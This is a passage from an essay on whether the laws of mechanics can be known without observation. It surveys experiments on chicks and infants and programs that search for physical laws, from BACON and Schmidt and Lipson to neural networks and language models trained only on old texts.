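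These results show that plenty of experience is not sufficient to teach Newtonian mechanics. They refute neither Kelly, who claims only that experience is necessary, nor Yudkowsky, who thinks humans waste most of their data. They also show that a mind can predict everyday motion well enough to catch a ball while believing a false theory of it, so a machine's success at predicting video would not by itself show that it had found Newton's laws.

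### Newborn chicks

Humans also seem to know some things about objects before they could have learned much. It is hard to test how early this knowledge appears, because nobody can raise babies in a world without ordinary objects. Psychologists can raise chicks that way. Chicks see and walk soon after hatching, and they become attached to the first moving object they see, which is called imprinting.

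Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported such an experiment in 2011. They raised each chick alone with a small object that became its companion, then let the chick watch the object disappear behind one of two identical screens. For the test, they replaced these with two screens that differed in height, width or slant, so that only one could hide an object of that size. The chicks consistently went to that one, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object.

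The training gave these chicks some experience of objects disappearing. Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman and colleagues removed even that in a study released in 2024. They raised chicks in chambers where the only objects the chicks saw were on displays. One group never saw an object pass behind another before being tested, but still searched in the right place. Another group saw an object go behind one screen and reappear from behind a different one thousands of times. These chicks, too, behaved as if a hidden object stays where it went.

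The second group of chicks did not reason well from data. Every relevant event they had seen contradicted their expectation that objects do not jump from place to place, and an open-minded Bayesian would soon have changed that expectation. The chicks acted like a reasoner that gives almost no probability to such jumps. Their expectation is correct in a farmyard, but the experiment suggests that they did not learn it by observing one.

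Chicks learn some things about objects after hatching. Samantha Wood and Justin Wood found in 2016 that chicks learned to recognise an object from new angles if they had seen it turn slowly during their first days, but did much worse if it had turned fast. In 2023 they and Lalit Pandey trained general-purpose neural networks on simulated images of what a chick in an experimental chamber would see. The networks also learned to recognise objects from new angles, with no more visual data than the chicks had. For this ability at least, a fairly general learner could manage with as little experience as a chick gets.

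Chicks may also be born with a bias related to gravity. In 2023, Larry Bliss and colleagues reported that chicks hatched in the dark preferred an object moving up to one moving down. The likely explanation is that things that rise against gravity are often alive. This bias is useful for finding a mother hen, but a chick can have it without expecting any particular acceleration.

### What infants expect

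Psychologists who study babies mostly measure how long they look. If infants look longer at an impossible event than at a similar possible one, psychologists infer that the impossible event violated an expectation. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. After five-month-olds had become used to the screen, the experimenters placed a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way, apparently through the box, than when it stopped against it.

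Spelke and colleagues reported in 1992 that infants as young as two and a half months expect objects to move along connected paths and not pass through one another. But the researchers found no such early grasp of gravity or inertia. Four-month-olds who watched a ball fall behind a cover looked no longer when it was revealed hanging in mid-air than when it had reached the floor. In a later study, infants of six months and younger did not seem to notice when a rolling ball changed direction behind a screen, and those of eight to ten months gave only weak signs of noticing.

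Other studies date some of this knowledge earlier. Amy Needham and Baillargeon found that infants of four and a half months look longer when a box stays up after a hand lets go of it in mid-air. But an infant can expect things to fall without expecting them to accelerate. In 1992 In-Kyeong Kim and Spelke showed infants balls that sped up or slowed down on a slope. Seven-month-olds looked longer at a ball that slowed down while rolling downhill, but five-month-olds did not.

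The earliest expectations are closer to Euler's impenetrability than to any of Newton's laws, and they do not determine how bodies move after they collide.

The method is controversial. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer argued in 1999 that infants look longer at the drawbridge that turns through 180 degrees because it moves more, whether or not a box is in the way. Markus Paulus went further in 2022, arguing that researchers should stop relying on such looking times. Francesco Margoni, Luca Surian and Baillargeon replied in 2024 that the expectations have appeared in many different experiments, including some that measure what infants do instead of where they look.

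Even if the expectations are real, infants might learn them. A three-month-old has been awake for roughly 750 hours, or about 80 million webcam frames. Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that a program learned several similar expectations from 28 hours of video, but only if its designers had it represent the scene as separate objects. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta found that a program without built-in objects also performed better than chance on such tests after training on a week of video. These results show that such expectations can be learned, but not that infants learn them this way. The experiments on chicks that had never seen one object hide another are better evidence for an inborn expectation.

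### Evolution as a source of experience

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued in a 1941 essay on Kant that inborn forms of thought are a priori for the individual but come from the experience of the species, much as a fish has fins before it enters the water because its ancestors lived there. This is the usual answer to the suggestion that inborn expectations show minds can know about the world without observing it. Chicks that looked for food or their mother in the wrong place would have left fewer descendants, so on this view the chick inherits the result of an enormous amount of data it never had to collect.

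Chicks inherit information that came from the world through natural selection, which is not observation in the ordinary sense because no ancestor had to notice anything or draw a conclusion. The chicks in Wood and Ullman's chambers expected objects to stay put in a place where they didn't, and they could not have discovered the error by examining the expectation itself. The expectation is not a priori knowledge, because it works only where the world resembles the one in which their ancestors lived.

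Evolution also could not have supplied the parts of Newtonian mechanics that a video of a falling apple does not show. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits, so it has ample room for a law a few hundred bits long. But an animal that expected gravity to weaken with the square of the distance would have gained nothing over one that expected it to be constant, because the two laws' predictions for a one-metre jump differ by nanometres.

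Joseph McIntyre, Myrka Zago and colleagues (2001) had astronauts on a space shuttle catch a ball launched toward them from above. The ball moved at constant speed in orbit, but the astronauts started to catch it too early, as if it were speeding up as it does on Earth. After two weeks in orbit, the error was smaller but still present. Because the astronauts were adults, the experiment cannot show whether they inherited this expectation or learned it over a lifetime of catching balls on the ground. Either way, they had a good rule for how things fall near the Earth's surface, and their experience in orbit did not replace it with a more general law.

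## Programs that search for the laws of mechanics, 1977–2026

A computer program starts only with what its designers give it, unlike chicks and human babies, which have expectations that no experimenter chose. The designers can therefore change one item and see what the program still finds. Since the 1970s researchers have written programs that search for laws in data, and some have claimed that their programs needed no knowledge of physics. Judging such a claim requires examining what the designers selected and built in, as well as the laws the program found.

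### BACON and Kepler's third law

*BACON* (Langley, 1977) describes a program that finds simple laws like those of the early physicists. The program compares columns of numbers. If two columns rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a column stays constant, it reports a law.

The usual demonstration uses three invented planets.

| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
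|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

With the figures for real planets printed in the *Principia*, D³/P² ranges from 0.991 for Saturn to 1.007 for Mercury, so the programmer has to decide how much variation still counts as constant. Critics also objected that the numbers given to BACON were not the ones Kepler had used.

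The choice of columns contributed more than the choice of tolerance. Astronomers needed Copernicus's arrangement of the solar system to turn the planets' directions into distances from the Sun. People given the two prepared columns can find the law too. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, mostly by searching through possible formulas as BACON does.

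A later version relied less on prepared columns. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that it could relate several experiments and discover which variables were irrelevant. The paper also reports that it found a version of the ideal gas law as well as Kepler's law, though Kepler's law describes motion and does not include force.

### Schmidt and Lipson's pendulums

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) took their data from real apparatus. They tracked cars sliding between springs on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Their program used a method called symbolic regression. It built formulas at random from arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and the measured quantities, then kept the formulas that scored best, altered them and tried again. They wrote that it found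 energy laws and others "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

The scoring rule was the important part, because a program that looks only for something constant can return sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 for every x. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by how well it predicted the way the measured quantities change together. Suppose a car between springs is at position x with velocity v. The recording shows how much v changes for each small change in x. If v² + cx² is constant, this ratio must equal −cx/v, and the program can adjust c until the prediction matches the recording. The formula sin²x + cos²x gives no prediction for this ratio, so it fails the test.

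The researchers steered the program toward different laws by choosing what to measure. When they supplied only the pendulum's position, it returned the equation of a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law for the pendulum and the single car.

The range of the data also mattered. The program found conservation of angular momentum from recordings of the double pendulum swinging wildly, where the law nearly holds because gravity has little effect at high speed. From gentle swings, it found approximations that hold only for small angles. It found the exact energy law when the researchers combined the two sets of recordings.

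Their choice of symbols had a smaller effect. When the program could not use sines and cosines, it described a pendulum at angle θ with angular velocity ω by ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The θ terms are the first terms in the series for the cosine in the true energy law, so the formula is accurate for moderate swings and increasingly wrong for large ones.

The search took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processors for the double pendulum, but only seven or eight when it began with terms from the laws of simpler apparatus. The program then listed about ten formulas, and the researchers picked one by hand. Schmidt said in *Being Isaac Newton* (2009), Cornell University's account of the work, that "we still need a human interpreter" to get from such formulas to a system's equations.

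### What the scoring rule contained

Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, researchers in Berkeley, disputed the claim that the program had used no physics. They first circulated their criticism in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment. A fuller version appeared three years later.

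In that version, Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, first showed that the published rule for systems with more than two variables cannot distinguish between formulas. Let s be the measured ratio of the change in one variable, x, to the change in another, y. Let f_x and f_y be the rates at which a candidate formula f changes with each. The published rule compares s with

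(f_y + f_x s)/(f_x + f_y/s).

The top of this fraction is always s times the bottom, so the fraction equals s for every formula, and a random string of symbols gets the same perfect score as a correct law.

Since the program had found real laws, Hillar and Sommer inferred that it must have used a different rule. They thought it probably compared simpler ratios, with either a plus or a minus sign between them. For a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, the two versions are

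a f_v + v f_x = 0  and  a f_v − v f_x = 0.

They argued that the first is a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's mechanics. The second becomes Newton's law when f is the energy of motion minus the potential energy, f = ½mv² − V(x). Then f_v is mv and f_x is −dV/dx, so the condition reduces to ma = −dV/dx. The right-hand side is the force, so a formula of this kind scores well only if it satisfies F = ma.

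Hillar and Sommer are right about the version with the minus sign, but the version with the plus sign is a less clear case. For a single car, it means only that f doesn't change with time, which is the definition of "conserved", and Laplace's rival mechanics also have conserved energies. But when two cars are joined by a spring, conservation requires only that the changes contributed by both cars add up to zero. A rule that makes one car's contribution zero by itself is stricter, and the extra condition comes from Hamilton's equations.

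So if Hillar and Sommer reconstructed the scoring rule correctly, some of the successes depended on physics in that rule. The rest still depended on people who knew to measure positions, velocities and accelerations.

### AI-Newton's 46 experiments

In *AI-Newton* (2025), Fang, Jian and colleagues at Peking University gave their program something closer to a whole course in mechanics. They prepared 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, including collisions, falling and swinging bodies, chains of balls and springs, and celestial bodies attracting one another. To simulate them, the researchers solved the equations of motion by computer and added random Gaussian errors to imitate imperfect measurements.

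They describe the program as having no prior physical knowledge. They did not supply mass, energy or force, but did supply positions and times, the types of object, and the layout and settings of each experiment. They also gave it algebra, differentiation and a way to define a measurable property of an object by recording how to measure it.

The program could therefore define velocity as the rate of change of position. To define mass, it hung a ball from a fixed spring and recorded how far the spring stretched, which measures gravitational mass. In some runs it instead used the frequency at which a ball on a spring oscillates, which measures inertial mass. The program found that the two masses always agreed and kept only one.

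Inertial and gravitational mass agreed in the simulation because the researchers had solved equations in which they are the same number. Newton found the agreement by experiment, using pendulums made from wooden boxes filled with gold, wheat and other materials. His pendulums could have swung out of time with each other.

The program reached the conservation of energy in stages.

1. In elastic collisions it found that the total kinetic energy stays constant, and it proposed this as a general law.
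2. The law failed for a ball on a spring. The program looked for a simple term that would restore it and found the energy stored in the spring.
3. It added a term for gravity near the ground in the same way, and another for the attraction between celestial bodies.

The program reached Newton's second law by a similar route, in the form that mass times acceleration plus the slopes of the potential energies equals zero. The result differed from the textbook version by a factor of 2, which depends on how the quantities are defined. In ten tests of up to 1,200 trials each, the program found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. It still found the important ones when some of the experiments were removed at random.

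Fang and colleagues can more justifiably claim to have left out the laws of motion than Schmidt and Lipson can, because their program had to build the concepts those laws use. But the rule in the second step is a strong assumption. Under it, the program keeps a law that has worked elsewhere and adds something to it, much as Pulte says Newton kept his axioms and revised the forces. The rule works in a simulation that obeys Newton's laws exactly, but applied to Mercury's orbit, it could have produced a small correction to the inverse-square law like Hall's.

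The designers also classed stones and celestial bodies together as "balls", so the program didn't have to discover that the same laws of motion apply to both. It still defined the energy of gravity near the ground and the energy of attraction between celestial bodies as two separate quantities. Newton connected the two by comparing the Moon with a falling stone.

*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a program that recovers universal gravitation from data on the Solar System and on planets of other stars. The program needs forces as input, but the force on a planet can't be measured directly, so the researchers calculated the forces from the planets' motions with Newton's second law. The program then combines these forces with Kepler's third law to get the inverse-square law. This repeats Newton's own derivation, with the researchers rather than the program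 supplying the second law.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

BACON, AI-Newton and similar programs produce formulas that people can read. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that the main effort has since shifted to neural networks that predict well but explain little, which reverses physicists' move from prediction toward understanding.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether such a network discovers Newton's laws when it is trained to predict orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and turned the positions into a sequence of symbols, 20 billion in all. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next symbol.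 The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers.

The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system. A few examples should have been enough if the network had organised what it learned around Newton's mechanics, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

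The researchers repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for the network's answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three did not contain the distance. When they gave a comparison program the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered m₁m₂/r² every time.

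The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its own orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so a planet's mass could affect the data only by moving its sun slightly. In our solar system, the Sun circles about 740,000 kilometres from its common centre of mass with Jupiter, while one step of the network's grid is about 2.1 million kilometres. The network therefore had almost no way to learn the planets' masses, which the comparison program received directly. This doesn't explain the missing distance, however, because the network had all the positions it needed to calculate distance.

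### Changing what the network assumes

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason and changed the network's built-in assumptions one at a time. They began with the grid of 7,000 steps. The network at first treated each step as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn from the data that step 3,000 lies next to step 3,001. They found that the network Vafa and colleagues had trained had learned this only roughly. Its representation of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces.

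So Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The team fixed this by adding random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for its own errors. It then predicted orbits well, but still did not calculate forces as precisely as Newton's law requires.

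Last, the researchers limited how much of the past the network could use. They searched the network's internal values for quantities that matched the force on the planet or the size and shape of its elliptical orbit. The table gives the approximate share of the variation in each quantity that they could recover from those values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Quantity | Network sees 2 past positions | Network sees 100 past positions |
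|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a hundred positions the network behaved like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. With two it behaved more like Newton. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. If Δt is the time between positions, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)².

The last two positions give everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration a, so a network given only those two positions has to calculate the acceleration from the planet's position. In these simulations, that acceleration is −r/|r|³, the inverse-square law.

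Liu and colleagues describe the limit of two positions as a minimal assumption, that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history. But they chose two because they knew that Newton's law involves acceleration. Under the older law F = kv, one position would be enough, since it determines the force and therefore the velocity. Choosing two gives the network much of what separates Newton's mechanics from the older view. Selecting for accuracy would not have produced this limit, because versions of the network that saw more positions made better long-range predictions.

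The method also relies on every simulated sun having the same mass. If the masses differed, as they did in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would give a planet's velocity but not how strongly its sun pulls, and the network would need at least a third position.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would do better in situations unlike those in its training. If something knocked a planet off course, for example, a network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would keep predicting the old orbit for a while. They acknowledge that their network does not output a law, and that they found the force inside it only because they knew what to look for.

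### Experiments in worlds with other laws

Chatbots raise a different problem because they are trained on physics textbooks and can recite Newton's laws. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing them in invented worlds where those laws are false. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the path from Kepler's data to Newton's and Maxwell's theories into four kinds of step and tests each separately. It presents these steps as the way physics ordinarily works, not as a description of scientific revolutions.

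*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets a language model run experiments in such worlds. In one, 26 particles move in a plane. A heavy "anchor" attracts the others with a force that falls off as 1/r, and a steady force also pushes everything north. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, had 16 rounds of experiments to find the laws.

The program found the 1/r attraction and explained it by adapting Kant's argument for the inverse-square law to two dimensions, where a body's influence spreads over a circle of circumference 2πr instead of a sphere. It also got the strength right. The designers had set the strength to 50, and the program's gravitational constant multiplied by the mass it gave the anchor is 7.96, which is 50/2π.

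But the model missed the northward force, and its explanation had all 26 particles attracting one another when only the anchor attracts anything. The benchmark's judge gave the explanation 4 out of 10.

The claim about mutual attraction probably came from the model's training data, since in our world every mass attracts every other. Its experiments could hardly have supported the claim, because it gave the anchor a mass of 10¹⁵ and the orbiting particles masses of 1, 2 and 4. By its own account, a particle's pull would then be at most four parts in 10¹⁵ of the anchor's at the same distance. Cotes had similarly objected to Newton that the planets' motion toward the Sun doesn't show that they pull on it.

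### Models that have read only old texts

Another way to keep a model from reciting laws it has read is to leave later physics out of its training data. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have trained models on old texts, though mostly for other purposes.

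Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a language model called TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. They collected 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent came from books in Harvard's libraries, and about 0.1 percent from a collection of Royal Society papers.

The researchers spent much of their effort keeping out modern material. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes by later editors, which they wrote rules to remove. Modern material also gets in when a model is taught to answer questions, because the example answers usually come from living people or modern chatbots. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of an old source passage plus a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which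 people then checked.

The researchers tested TypewriterLM on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned increasingly low probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern model showed no such change. This is good evidence that the cutoff mostly worked. The researchers did not ask TypewriterLM to discover any physics.

Talkie, a larger model by Nick Levine and colleagues, was trained on 260 billion tokens of text with a cutoff of 1930. Luo and colleagues report that it can still name the American president of 1936. If that fact leaked into the training data, a sentence about curved space might have too, and nobody could tell whether the model had rediscovered general relativity or learned it from its training data. Talkie would be unsuitable for Hassabis's test even without leaks, since general relativity had been in print for 15 years by 1930.

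Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has an earlier cutoff, 1900, so it suits questions about both relativity and quantum theory. It is also the smallest of the three. The table shows the scores that Luo and colleagues report for two sets of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, with a small modern model for comparison. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

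| Model | Texts up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from the questions, which use modern language and assume modern knowledge. But GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model at that level is a poor stand-in for Einstein, so its failure to find relativity would be very weak evidence about what was possible in 1900.

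Writing free answers is harder still for these models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie led the openly available models when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old texts could not compete with commercial ones. This second test is closer to the task of a physicist in 1911, who would have had to write a theory rather than recognise one.

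A success would also have to be interpreted carefully, because the question can contain part of the answer. Someone who asks a model to consider Fizeau's flowing water and a magnet and coil has already selected, from everything physicists knew in 1900, observations that turned out to matter. A judge who knows relativity may also read it into a vague sentence that a reader in 1900 would have passed over.

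Even a perfect version of Hassabis's test would rely on observation. A library of 1911 contains Newton's pendulum trials, Eötvös's finer comparison of gravitational and inertial mass, and Newcomb's figure of 43 arcseconds for Mercury. It also contains Riemann's geometry and Einstein's 1905 theory, at least if it includes texts in German. Like Einstein, the model would have made none of these observations itself. The test therefore measures how far a reasoner can get with other people's observations without being told the theory that explains them.

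### Machine-written mathematics

Computers have made their clearest progress without data in mathematics, where proofs need no observations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. The Navier–Stokes result should therefore count as a claim until a proof checker or independent mathematicians confirm the whole argument.

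Take the Navier–Stokes equations, which are Euler's equations for fluids with friction added. For a fluid such as water, whose density hardly changes, they give

ρ dv/dt = −∇p + μ∇²v + ρg,

where μ is the viscosity, a measure of how strongly neighbouring layers of fluid drag on each other. The famous question about them is whether a flow in three dimensions that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time.

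Neither answer would show that water obeys the equations, which treat water as continuous even though it consists of molecules. If someone proved that the speed can become infinite, physicists would conclude that the equations stop describing water before that point. If someone proved that the flow always stays smooth, physicists would still have to measure μ, for example by timing how fast water runs through a narrow tube.

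D'Alembert's paradox is an older example of the same limit. A proof checker could confirm his calculation today, but it could not establish that boats meet resistance.
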